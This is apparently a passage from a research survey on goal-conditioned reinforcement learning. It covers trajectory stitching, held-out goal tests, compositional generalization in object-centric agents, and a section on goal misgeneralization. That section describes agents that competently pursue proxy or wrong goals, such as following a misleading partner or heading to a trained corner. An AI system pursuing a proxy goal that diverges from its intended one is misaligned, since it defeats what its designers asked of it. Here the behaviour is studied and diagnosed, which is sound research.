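| Task | Plain imitation | Temporal representation alignment | BYOL-γ | TD-SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 45 | 54 | 58 | 64 |
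| Four-legged robot, large maze | 3 | 11 | 19 | 23 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29 | 45 | 51 | 42 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Four-legged robot with a ball | 24 | 14 | 25 | 22 |

BYOL-γ had the highest average on these tasks, narrowly ahead of TD-SR. For each added objective, the researchers tried four weights per environment and reported the best result, which favors these methods over plain imitation. Success fell for every method as goals moved more than four cells away, the length of the recordings. BYOL-γ declined most slowly, but it never reached the farthest goals in the largest maze.

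### Generating the missing pairs

A more direct approach is to change the training goals. Ghugare and colleagues grouped similar states into clusters. For each recorded action, they picked another state from the original goal's cluster and drew a new goal from later in that state's trajectory. This improved the simpler network's success on five of six maze tasks. However, the method needs a reliable measure of similarity, and each new goal connects only two trajectories.

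In later work, Lawson and colleagues replaced the clusters with a geometric horizon model, the same kind of generative model of future states that they used for contrastive agents. Their method is called TD-Aug. For a state s and action a, the model M satisfies

M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ E[ M(· | s′, a′) ],

where P is the distribution of the next state s′, and a′ is an action that the recorded behavior would take there. A sample is the next state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a sample from the model at the next state. In the small graph, the model at A can therefore produce C, by going right to B and continuing with what the recordings do from B. The policy then trains to imitate "right" at A with C as the goal. Generated goals make up half of its training goals.

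Long chains of such predictions accumulate errors. TD-Aug reduces them by using recorded future states for the near part of the prediction and the model's own predictions only for the later part. On four mazes with a moving point, TD-Aug succeeded 79% of the time on average, compared with 31% for plain imitation, 50% for clustering, 37% for a model trained only on recorded futures, and 45% for one trained by the plain equation above. In the largest maze, TD-Aug succeeded 54% of the time, and all of these alternatives except clustering scored zero.

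TD-Aug also helped a robot arm trained on recordings that each showed only one action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button. Its success rate on tasks with several steps rose from 13% to 52%. These gains depended on temporal-difference learning, which was used to train the model that generates goals, not the policy. These agents learned from fixed sets of short recordings, whereas the agents in the box experiments could collect new data.

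BYOL-γ and TD-Aug were both tested on two tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze from images. Each cell shows success with imitation alone, then with the method added.

| Maze | BYOL-γ | TD-Aug |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 67% → 68% | 45% → 84% |
| Large | 24% → 26% | 12% → 28% |

The gain is much larger with TD-Aug, but its imitation baseline was weaker because it encoded the current image and the goal image separately. The two papers also report different scores for the same contrastive method (69% and 11% in one, 82% and 29% in the other), so small differences between their final scores mean little. On the large maze, the two methods score almost the same. Nobody has yet compared them using the same policy network.

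### Building a test with withheld pairs

The D4RL mazes have long been used to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of their test pairs were already in the training data. In the replacement datasets they built, each data-collecting policy stays in its own region, the regions overlap only slightly, and test pairs start in one region and end in another. The D4RL robot also often moved in a direction that depended only on its location, so an agent could copy that direction without using the goal. To prevent this, the researchers randomized the starts and goals within each region.

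To withhold travel from region A to region C, a designer should remove every trajectory that visits A and later visits C, even if it started elsewhere and was meant to reach a different goal. A 200-step trajectory contains 20,100 ordered pairs of an earlier and a later state, and future relabeling can use any of them. Instead of listing every pair, the designer can find the first visit to A and the last visit to C in each trajectory. If the visit to A comes first, relabeling can produce the withheld pair. In continuous spaces, the regions should extend beyond the test states by at least the distance within which a goal counts as reached.

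The remaining data must still make the task possible. The designer can build a graph from the recorded transitions and check that a route from A to C exists, that A occurs as a start, and that C occurs as a goal. It also helps to check whether the states along the route are familiar, so that the test doesn't also depend on how the agent handles new states.

The designer should also check the training batches, because random goals will pair A with C even if no trajectory connects them. If each region holds 5% of the states and 30% of goals are random, about 750 of every million training examples pair a state in A with a goal in C. Temporal-difference learning needs such examples to stitch, and TD-Aug creates them deliberately, so removing them would disable the methods under test. The designer should instead require that no trajectory connects A to C and report how often each method trains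 on examples that pair them. For an online agent, the designer has to count both connecting trajectories and these examples across everything the agent recorded during training, because its own exploration can connect the regions.

Withheld pairs of start and goal tend to be farther apart than familiar ones. To separate the effect of distance from that of the new pairing, the designer can include familiar pairs with the same shortest-path length, and report success at one, two and four times the longest distance in training. If no familiar pair is that long, a waypoint can help locate the problem. An agent that fails when told to go from A to C but succeeds when told to go to B and then to C has the necessary skills but doesn't combine them. If it also fails with the waypoint, the problem may lie in one of the short trips. Changing the goal while the agent remains at A can also expose a shortcut.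 If the agent takes the same first action when the goals require different ones, its success on the withheld pair may be luck.

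## Testing new combinations of objects and attributes

In a test of a new combination, such as the blue cube in the square tray, every part of the goal has to be familiar and only the combination can be new.

### A grid with four missing pairs

Suppose a red, a blue, a green and a yellow cube lie on a table with four marked positions. Each goal names one cube and one position, which gives 16 possible goals. The agent trains on 12 of them.

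| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Withheld | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Blue | Trained | Withheld | Trained | Trained |
| Green | Trained | Trained | Withheld | Trained |
| Yellow | Trained | Trained | Trained | Withheld |

Every color and every position still appears in three training goals. All four cubes must be on the table during the test, because with a single cube the agent could ignore the color and still succeed.

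An encoder can fill the gaps if it adds a vector for the color to a vector for the position:

ψ(color, position) = u(color) + v(position).

The latent goal for red and position 1 then follows from three trained pairs:

ψ(red, 1) = ψ(red, 2) + ψ(green, 1) − ψ(green, 2).

The parts for green and position 2 cancel, leaving u(red) + v(1). An encoder that memorizes pairs could instead give each of the 12 trained goals an unrelated vector. It could fit the training data just as well, but its outputs for the four withheld goals would be arbitrary, like the random codes for maze cells that were never training goals.

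Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, use grids of this kind to test image recognition. They prove that if representations are additive, two combinations per color and per position are enough for perfect generalization. When they trained networks from scratch, generalization improved with more attribute values and more combinations, but not with more images of the same combinations. The networks' representations became additive only when the training data was very diverse. In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), they prove that under standard training, generalizing to unseen combinations requires additive representations in which the parts for different attributes are at right angles. The widely used CLIP, SigLIP and DINO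 families of image encoders have this structure only partly.

The test is harder to run on a goal-conditioned agent. Even with an additive encoder, the policy has to respond correctly to a sum it has never received. The designer also has to check that the red cube never slid onto position 1 during training, because relabeling would turn that into a training goal. Training a second agent on all 16 goals would show how hard the four withheld goals are for an agent that has trained on them.

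Results for one pair of attributes may not carry over to another. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that some pairs, such as size and height in one dataset, are much harder for vision models to recombine than others.

### More objects and new objects

Researchers also use the term "compositional generalization" for tests with more objects than in training, and they often test new kinds of objects in the same experiments. These tests make different demands on the agent.

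| Test | Training | Request at run time | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 12 of the 16 pairs | The red cube to position 1 | Separate handling of color and position |
| More objects | Three cubes at a time | Six cubes at a time | The same skill for each cube, in a more crowded scene |
| New object | Cubes only | A T-shaped block | Recognition of the new shape, and pushes that suit it |

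An agent that has memorized all 16 pairs might handle six cubes at once, because each cube's goal is familiar, but still fail on a seventeenth pair. An agent that separates color from position perfectly may have a network with room for only three cubes. Neither skill helps an agent push a T-shaped block, which turns differently from a cube.

### One vector per object

If an encoder compresses a whole scene into one vector, information about different objects can overlap, and the agent may be unable to tell which color belongs to which position. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) addressed this "binding problem" by giving each object its own vector. Its agent, SMORL, pursues the goal one object at a time, which works poorly when objects get in each other's way.

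Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, built an agent that considers all the objects together. It chooses an action in four steps:

1. A pretrained image model splits each camera image of the current scene, and each goal image, into 24 "particles". Each particle has a position, a size and a few numbers that describe its appearance.
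2. The particles of the current scene exchange information, so that the agent can take account of a cube that blocks another.
3. Each current particle collects information from the goal particles that match it.
4. After another exchange, the network combines the particles into one vector and computes the action.

Steps 2 and 3 use attention. For a current particle xᵢ and goal particles yⱼ, the output of step 3 is a weighted average,

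zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(yⱼ), where αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp( q(xᵢ) · k(yⱼ) / √d ).

The functions q, k and v are learned, d is the length of the vectors, and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. If the red cube's vector gets a high score with the red goal particle, the output mostly contains the red goal's position. No one labels the matches, so the network has to learn them from the reward.

The network applies the same three functions to every particle, so it can process six cubes without new parameters. But matching a cube to its goal gets harder with more objects. Suppose the red cube's score, after the division by √d, is 2 for the red goal and 0 for every other goal. With three goals, the red one gets 79% of the attention weight. With six, it gets only 60%, and the rest pulls the average toward the wrong positions. The network can reduce this effect by learning larger differences between scores.

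Haramati and colleagues prove a bound for tasks whose optimal values have a similar attention structure. If the learned values are within ε of the optimal ones for up to M objects, and the attention weights are within δ, then the error for M + k objects is at most

3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) δ / (1 − γ), for k up to M − 1.

The error therefore grows at most linearly with the number of extra objects. With M = 3, however, the bound covers only five objects, and it multiplies δ by 850 when γ = 0.98. An error of 0.01 in the attention weights would allow a value error of 8.5, when no value exceeds 50.

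### From three cubes to six

Haramati and colleagues trained their agent online, in simulation, to push three cubes to the positions in a goal image, with each cube a different color from a set of six. They then tested it with one to six cubes. Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *EC-Diffuser* with an agent that learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. EC-Diffuser also uses attention and one vector per object. It generates the next actions and future particles together by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

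For each agent, the table gives the percentage of trials in which every cube reached its goal and the percentage of individual cubes that reached their goals.

| Cubes | Entity-centric RL, all cubes | Entity-centric RL, each cube | EC-Diffuser, all cubes | EC-Diffuser, each cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 96 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| 3 (training) | 84 | 94 | 83 | 89 |
| 4 | 72 | 91 | 63 | 86 |
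| 5 | 57 | 88 | 45 | 77 |
| 6 | 40 | 83 | 24 | 71 |

Part of the drop occurs because the agent has more chances to fail in a trial with more cubes. If the first agent still placed each cube 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would place all six in about 70% of trials. The measured rate was 40%, so each cube also became harder to handle.

The agents' image model had trained on pictures of six cubes, so only the policies were tested on an unfamiliar number. Their performance depended heavily on how many cubes they had trained with. When Haramati and colleagues trained an agent with two cubes and tested it with three, the average distance of the worst-placed cube from its goal nearly quadrupled, from 0.024 to 0.091. An agent trained with three cubes reached that distance only when tested with six. The researchers suggest that three cubes get in each other's way often enough for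 the agent to learn to handle it.

The network's structure also mattered. When Qi and colleagues replaced the object vectors with a single vector for the whole scene, success fell from 95% to 83% with one cube and from 89% to 1% with three. A similar diffusion policy that used object vectors but generated only actions placed 12% of the cubes in the six-cube test.

Qi and colleagues also tested new combinations of goals. They trained the agent to turn three T-shaped blocks of different colors, each to its color's target angle. The tests used three or four blocks, some of which shared a color and a target. The average error was 47 degrees in the training setup, 45 degrees with three blocks and fewer targets, and 53 to 54 degrees with four blocks, compared with 90 degrees for random behavior. The small increase with four blocks shows that the skill carried over, but the agent was already inaccurate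 on familiar goals.

### New objects and failures of matching

Both agents did well with new objects that behaved like cubes. The online agent's success rate with three objects was 92% for familiar cubes, 90% for star-shaped blocks and 75% for cubes 20 times as heavy, but only 3% for blocks twice as long and twice as wide. EC-Diffuser succeeded 89% of the time with stars and 14% with T-shaped blocks. Its image model represented a T-shaped block as a cluster of cubes, which looked right but gave the policy no information about how the block would turn.

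New colors cause a different problem, because the agent uses color to match each cube to its goal. The image model maps an unfamiliar color to the nearest familiar one, such as orange to yellow or pink to purple. Two cubes can then look the same to the policy, or shading can make one cube appear as different colors in the current and goal images. The online agent's success rate fell to 38% with colors that were new only to the policy, and to 55% with colors that were new to both the policy and the image model. Haramati and colleagues think the combination of colors matters more than whether the image model was trained on each one.

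An agent that confuses two cubes can push both skillfully and still fail by moving the red cube to the blue cube's place. A designer can check for this by swapping the cubes' colors in the goal image without changing the positions. The agent should then swap the cubes' destinations.

Matching also fails if the image model doesn't separate the objects. Haramati and colleagues tried another image model, Slot Attention, which often put two cubes into a single vector. The agent learned to push both cubes to the midpoint between their goals and almost never succeeded at the task. Aiming for the midpoint may have been the best it could do, since it could infer only one location for the two cubes.

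Matching can go wrong during training too. In the main experiments, the simulator computed the reward from the true positions of the cubes. When the researchers instead computed it from images, pairing objects by appearance, success with three cubes fell from 92% to 58%. They attribute the drop to noise in the image model and to cubes blocking each other from the camera's view.

### A successor that adds subgoals

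*Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to both 2024 agents. The new agent learns offline from a sparse reward and splits a large goal into smaller ones. A diffusion model proposes several subgoals, each a set of object vectors. The agent discards those whose estimated value from the current state is too low, which suggests that they are out of reach. It then pursues the remaining subgoal with the highest estimated value for reaching the final goal. If none scores higher on this estimate than the current state, it pursues the final goal directly.

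The proposed subgoals tend to move only a few objects at a time, although the training objective doesn't require this. On the hardest task, the method's success rate was more than 2.5 times that of the same agent without subgoals, and the researchers report that the method also generalizes to more objects. However, the agent uses learned values to choose its subgoals, so it can accept an unreachable one if it overrates an unfamiliar arrangement of objects.

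### Withheld combinations in vision models

The cube experiments varied the number of objects but did not withhold particular combinations of color and position from training. Studies of vision models have tested withheld combinations, but those studies did not involve agents.

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to answer questions about pictures of several objects. In one of their three visual worlds, objects can combine shape, size and material in 192 ways. They reserved 20% of these combinations for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total. They compared DINOv2, which produces a vector for each of 256 image patches, with a version that compresses these into seven object vectors. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the withheld combinations for a small and a large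 question-answering network.

| Combinations in training | Patches, small network | Objects, small network | Patches, large network | Objects, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Object vectors helped most with the small network. With the large one, the advantage was small or absent, and neither representation made up for missing combinations.

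The researchers also trained a network that received the true properties of each object instead of an image. It answered nearly all questions correctly after training on 80% of the combinations, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on only 20% of them. Its input separated the properties perfectly, so the errors came from how the network used them. A goal-conditioned policy could fail in the same way even with a perfect goal encoder. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise concludes that the structure of a network's computation has to match that of the task.

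*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) found that the result also depends on which attributes are tested and how the test measures success. A model with object vectors could redraw a familiar shape in a withheld color, but it distorted a heart at withheld rotations. The researchers suspected that the rotated heart contained small visual details missing from the training images, so they built a dataset of shapes made only of straight lines and right angles. A simplified version of the model redrew withheld rotations of these shapes well.

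But a classifier trained to identify the shape from the model's vectors was 98% accurate on familiar combinations and only 50% accurate on withheld ones. Like the classifier, a policy has to extract the relevant information from a vector, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the agent will act correctly. Each test used only one training run.

### Goals as sets of logical facts

A goal can also be a list of facts, such as on(red, blue) and on(blue, green) for a tower of three blocks. The agent reaches the goal when all the listed facts are true, regardless of the rest of the state. Because the facts name the objects, the agent doesn't have to match objects by appearance.

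*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) trained agents on planning problems in this form. The network computes a vector for each object and applies the same learned functions to every object, so it can handle any number of objects. In the block-stacking problems, the agents trained with 2 to 14 blocks and were tested with 20 to 50.

The researchers compared three kinds of hindsight relabeling. The first uses the complete final state as the substitute goal. The second uses the largest part of the original goal that the agent achieved. The third replaces the named objects with variables, so a tower built from the wrong blocks still counts as a tower.

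| Substitute goal | Share of 1,500 test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete state | 51.0% |
| Achieved part of the original goal | 82.4% |
| Same pattern with other objects | 78.6% |

LAMA, an established planning program, solved 80.8%. In block stacking, the second and third kinds solved all 100 test problems, and the first solved 98. These figures come from the best of ten models for each type of problem, selected by performance on validation problems, so a typical training run may do worse.

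The second kind of relabeling does not help when the goal is a single fact that the agent never achieves. In a maze, it produced no successful training example in 120 hours. The third kind relabels with the location the agent reached, and agents trained with it learned to solve every test maze. With either kind, agents solved at most 12 of 100 delivery problems, in which a truck has to take several packages to the same place, one at a time. Random exploration rarely delivered more than one package, so the agents typically learned to deliver only one.

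Relabeling can also hide irreversible mistakes. In one domain, the agent makes sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If it uses up the gluten-free ingredients too early, it can't feed everyone, but relabeling counts the attempt as a success for the children the agent did feed. The agent then gets no example of how to avoid the mistake.

Logical goals require someone to supply the list of objects and facts, so these experiments show that a policy can handle more objects once perception is solved, but they do not test perception.

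### Goals as object masks

A mask marks the target object in the agent's camera image. It is an extra image channel in which the target's pixels are 1 and all others are 0, and the system updates it at every step. The policy gets the target's location from the mask and relies on a separate object detector to identify the target.

In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two simulated robot arms to reach everyday objects, such as a banana or a donut. They used 15 of 20 objects for training and held out the other five. With object masks as the goal, the arms came within 10 cm of the target in 99.9% of trials for both training and held-out objects. With the target's true 3D position as the goal, they did so in 98.9% of trials for training objects and 98.8% for held-out ones.

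Agents that received the goal as a close-up image, an embedding of the object's name or a one-hot code learned poorly. A one-hot code has a separate input for each object. The inputs for held-out objects are always 0 during training, so the agent cannot learn what they mean, whereas a mask has the same meaning for every object.

The test covers reaching for new objects but not grasping them. In a separate experiment, the arm learned to pick up objects, but the researchers tested it on the six objects it had trained on. A single mask also can't represent a goal such as putting the blue cube in the square tray, which would need a second mask for the tray.

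Results outside the simulator depend on the detector. A real arm learning from scratch did much better with masks from Detic than with masks from Grounding DINO, both of which are pretrained detectors. If the detector marks the wrong object, the arm may reach it as smoothly as it would the right one.

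## Telling inability from competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Suppose two robot arms each push a cube to the requested spot in 40 of 100 trials. In the other 60, arm A usually slides the cube neatly to the wrong spot, while arm B knocks it about or stalls. We can't tell these failures apart from the success rate alone.

Inability and competent pursuit of the wrong goal need different fixes, and a fix for the first could make the second worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a policy that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of the reward. Improving the world model makes the policy less clumsy, but if the reward model is biased toward the wrong outcome, the policy will also reach that outcome more reliably.

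### Two definitions from 2022

Langosco and colleagues made the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ. In one, the policy is an "agent" that pursues some reward R. In the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d for choosing actions, with no goal. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

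where η gives the prior weight of each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns little reward in the new environment but p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

In a small grid where any open cell could be the goal, a policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. A policy that got stuck when its starting point changed had a 7% probability. Calculating these probabilities quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it is hard to choose sensible prior weights over goals.

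In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues added the requirement that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally called a system capable if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Under this condition, an agent that goes elsewhere because the requested goal is infeasible does not count as an example of goal misgeneralization. A formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also requires the agent to keep its capabilities.

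Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner skillfully past every obstacle, even though it could observe that it was losing reward at the wrong spheres. It scored far below a random policy, so the competent failure was the worse of the two here.

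### A procedure for sorting failures

A designer can sort an agent's failures without computing the probabilities above:

1. Withhold some goals from both the commanded and the relabeled training goals. Confirm that a planner or a human operator can reach each of them.
2. Request each goal from several starts that are not close to any trained goal, and log the goal that the network receives.
3. Record where the agent ends up and whether it stays there.
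4. Measure the physical distance from that final state to the requested goal and to every trained goal. Then encode the final state and all the goals, and compare the same distances in latent space.
5. Record the predicted value of the requested goal at the start and at the end of each run.

Logging the goal an agent receives guards against concluding that it ignored a goal it was never given. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark for robots that take written instructions, describes a policy that carried out its usual task even when the instruction was "xxx". Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, report that in two of the benchmark's other tests, the released code gave the policy the original instruction instead of the changed one. If the "xxx" test had the same fault, the policy was still receiving its original instruction.

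It also helps to record separately what the robot tried to do and whether it succeeded. In one example from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), a robot told to pick up a can of Fanta went for the right can in 9 of 10 trials and picked it up in 6. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives half of the score for reaching the correct object and half for lifting it. Reaching the wrong object suggests that the policy misread the instruction, while failing to lift the right one suggests a problem with control.

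In a made-up example, the designer asks both arms to move a cube to 20 withheld goals, with five starts per goal. The table is 100 cm by 60 cm and has 30 trained goals. A cube counts as being at a goal if it comes to rest within 3 cm of it.

| Outcome of 100 requests | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the requested goal | 40 | 40 |
| Settled at another trained goal | 45 | 6 |
| No stable end at any of these goals | 15 | 54 |

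Some cubes will stop near a trained goal by chance. The 30 circles of radius 3 cm cover about 850 of the table's 6,000 square centimeters, or 14%. If the cube ended at a random spot in all 60 failures, it would be at a trained goal in about 8 of them. Arm B's count of 6 is no higher than chance would produce, but arm A's count of 45 is far higher.

This baseline is rough because cubes may collect in the middle of the table, where many training goals also lie. A better one uses the final positions of a policy that can't perceive the goal. Langosco and colleagues calculated a similar baseline for CoinRun, a platform game, by working out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. They trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it at test time, and most agents ran past it to the end. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end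 missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so they may not have ignored it completely.

Starting the cube from different positions helps show whether an arm is moving it to a particular place or repeating a movement. An arm that always pushes the cube 20 cm to the left leaves it in a different place from each start. Suppose arm A's 45 cases come from nine requested goals with five starts each, and for each request the cube ended at a single trained goal from all five starts. That is good evidence of goal-directed behavior, unless the table has a corner or rim that traps cubes. The designer should therefore check that different requests lead to different places. If they all lead to one place, the request may have no effect on what the arm does.

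An agent can also consistently settle at a spot that was never a training goal, for example because its encoder compresses distant goals. Comparison with the chance baseline would not detect this, but repeating each goal from different starts would. But results from the five starts for one goal are not independent, so the uncertainty depends more on the number of goals (20) than on the number of requests (100).

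Comparing physical and latent distances can suggest a cause. Suppose that for seven of arm A's nine misdirected goals, the cube ended at the trained goal closest to the requested goal in latent space, but that this goal was also the physically closest in only two cases. If the final goal were chosen at random from the 30 trained goals, it would be the closest in latent space for an average of only 0.3 of the nine. The encoder would then be the most likely cause.

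The predicted value is another clue. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal. If the value for the requested goal is near 1 while the cube rests at the wrong spot, the value function represents that spot as the goal. If the value is low but the arm still stays there, the policy and the value function don't match. Langosco and colleagues found such a mismatch in CoinRun, where the value function was highest just before the end wall. When they made that wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

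### Two interventions that locate the fault

The designer can also change the goal input and see whether the behavior follows. One way is to keep the same start but replace the withheld goal's latent representation with that of a trained goal in the same area. Another is to bypass the learned encoder by giving the policy an exact description of the withheld goal, such as its true coordinates.

| Known latent goal swapped in | Exact description of the withheld goal | Likely fault |
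|---|---|---|
| Reaches the known goal | Reaches the withheld goal | The encoder |
| Reaches the known goal | Still settles at the wrong goal | The value function or the policy |
| Still settles at the wrong goal | Still settles at the wrong goal | The policy ignores its goal input |
| Flounders | Flounders | The policy's skill in these states |

To find out whether the value function or the policy is at fault, the designer can compare the estimated values of different actions along the route. If the action with the highest value leads toward the requested goal but the policy takes a different one, the policy is at fault. If the wrong action has the highest value, the value function is at fault, provided that the policy was trained to maximize it. If the policy was instead trained by weighted imitation, the error would lie in the policy's own extrapolation.

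A policy trained on latent goals can't take coordinates as input, so testing the exact description usually requires a second policy, trained on the same data with coordinates as its goals. The second policy may also fail, because the withheld goal's coordinates can lie outside the range it was trained on. Success with the exact description is therefore strong evidence that the encoder caused the original failure, but failure doesn't rule the encoder out. The designer can also freeze the original policy and search for a latent vector that makes it reach the withheld goal. If one exists, the policy has the necessary skill, and the encoder supplied the wrong vector.

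Goal swaps need a control, because replacing the goal with any other vector may change the behavior. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) held the policy and the state fixed and replaced the final goal with either the midpoint of a shortest path or an off-path point at the same distance. It then compared the resulting action with the action for the final goal, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). The cosine averaged 0.79 for the midpoint and −0.07 for the off-path point, so the policy was responding to the direction of the goal and not just its distance.

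Chen and colleagues took a robot policy that follows written instructions and replaced the part of its internal state that the action network reads with the same part computed for another task. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 control runs. The arm never completed the other task, perhaps because the swap also replaced the policy's view of the current scene with an old image. A swap in a goal-conditioned agent should therefore change the latent goal and leave the current observation unchanged.

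Incompetence and pursuit of the wrong goal sometimes have the same cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose their own targets and estimate which ones they can reach. It argues that better estimates reduce both failures, because the agent is less likely to favor a bad target.

### Experiments on agents with no separate goal input

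Most experiments on goal misgeneralization, including those of Langosco and colleagues, use agents that don't receive the goal as a separate input. Shah and colleagues' reinforcement learning agents didn't either, although the language models in their examples received written requests. These experiments show that training can produce agents that competently pursue the wrong goal, but they don't test how an agent interprets an unfamiliar latent goal.

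In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring color to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result and traced it to the color channel the agent happened to use to detect the object. The preference is therefore weak evidence about how agents treat color and shape in general.

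Brown and Young studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 maze agents, 12 on one goal object and 96 on two in sequence. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair. Some objects had a color or shape that never appeared in training.

Researchers tested whether an agent's choices were consistent by giving each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 90% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would get about half right. The agents usually favored objects that shared features with their training goals, and shape tended to matter more than color. After training on a second goal, the agents still favored features of their first.

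The 90% figure measures consistency, not competence. An agent that rarely reached either object could still show a consistent preference in the runs where it did, so it matters that Brown and Young recorded the runs in which the agent reached neither. They used one network design, one training algorithm and one training run per sequence of goals.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured pursuit of the wrong goal directly. In one of its three environments, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behavior as the true goal in training but not elsewhere. The agent can learn the difference only from levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

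After training, the researchers also scored each agent on the proxy goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the corner. They never used this reward in training. Agents that did poorly at finding the cheese when it was moved scored well on the proxy and on ordinary levels, so they could still navigate but were mostly going to the wrong place. The same check works for a goal-conditioned agent if the designer scores each run as though the agent had been asked for the nearest trained goal.

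With standard training, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the training levels separated the two goals. In another environment, they stopped at about 1%. The paper proves that agents can keep pursuing the proxy whenever such levels are rare. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and these levels make up a share α of training, a policy that always pursues the proxy can come within α of the best possible training return.

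In the proposed remedy, an adversary chooses training levels where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, it has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary chooses those levels more often. The paper proves that if a policy can observe the whole level and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, it is within ε of optimal on any mix of the available levels.

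In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of levels separated the goals. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training because its regret estimates were biased. When the researchers moved the cheese to 122 positions in the same maze, some regret-trained agents still failed at some of them. Regret-based training also needs levels that separate the goals, which a designer with a fixed dataset may not have.

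### How often unseen goals end at a familiar one

No published study appears to have measured how often a goal-conditioned reinforcement learning agent, given a feasible goal outside its training data, settles at a nearby goal from training. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose robot policies receive goals in words but learn by imitation. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 simulated trials and labeled what one policy did.

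| Behavior | Trials |
|---|---|
| Carried out the original task | 200 |
| Carried out another trained task | 59 |
| Combined parts of familiar tasks | 5 |
| Followed the changed request, at least approximately | 101 |
| Collapsed with no coherent movement | 16 |

In 264 of the 280 failures, the robot's behavior was coherent and familiar. A second person labeled 117 of the trials and agreed with the first on whether the behavior was familiar in 91% of them. A different robot policy also followed familiar behavior in 73% of the same tests.

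The robots could still see objects and adjust to their positions. In nine trials, the researchers put a different object where the named one usually was and shifted it by 10 cm. The policy tracked the wrong object to its new position every time.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the policy chose the trained task most similar to the request. In 45 runs that ended in another trained task, they ranked ten tasks by how close each task's internal representation was to that of the new request. The task the robot carried out ranked first in 34 runs, compared with only 22 when they ranked the tasks by word similarity. This resembles a policy settling at the nearest trained goal in latent space. But the researchers selected only runs that ended in another trained task, so the result doesn't show how often runs end that way.

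They also designed the 381 tests to expose particular weaknesses, so the proportions don't apply to unseen requests in general. Many tests changed the scene, either along with the goal or instead of it, and in some of them the familiar behavior could still have been correct.

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the claim that agents given unseen goals often end up at nearby trained ones therefore rests on mechanisms and examples. An encoder can give an unseen goal the same representation as a familiar one, and projecting a goal onto limited features can make another state score higher than the goal itself. In the semicircle task, the pessimistic agent trained on clean expert data stayed in the half of the circle that its data covered.

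## Measuring how unfamiliar a goal is

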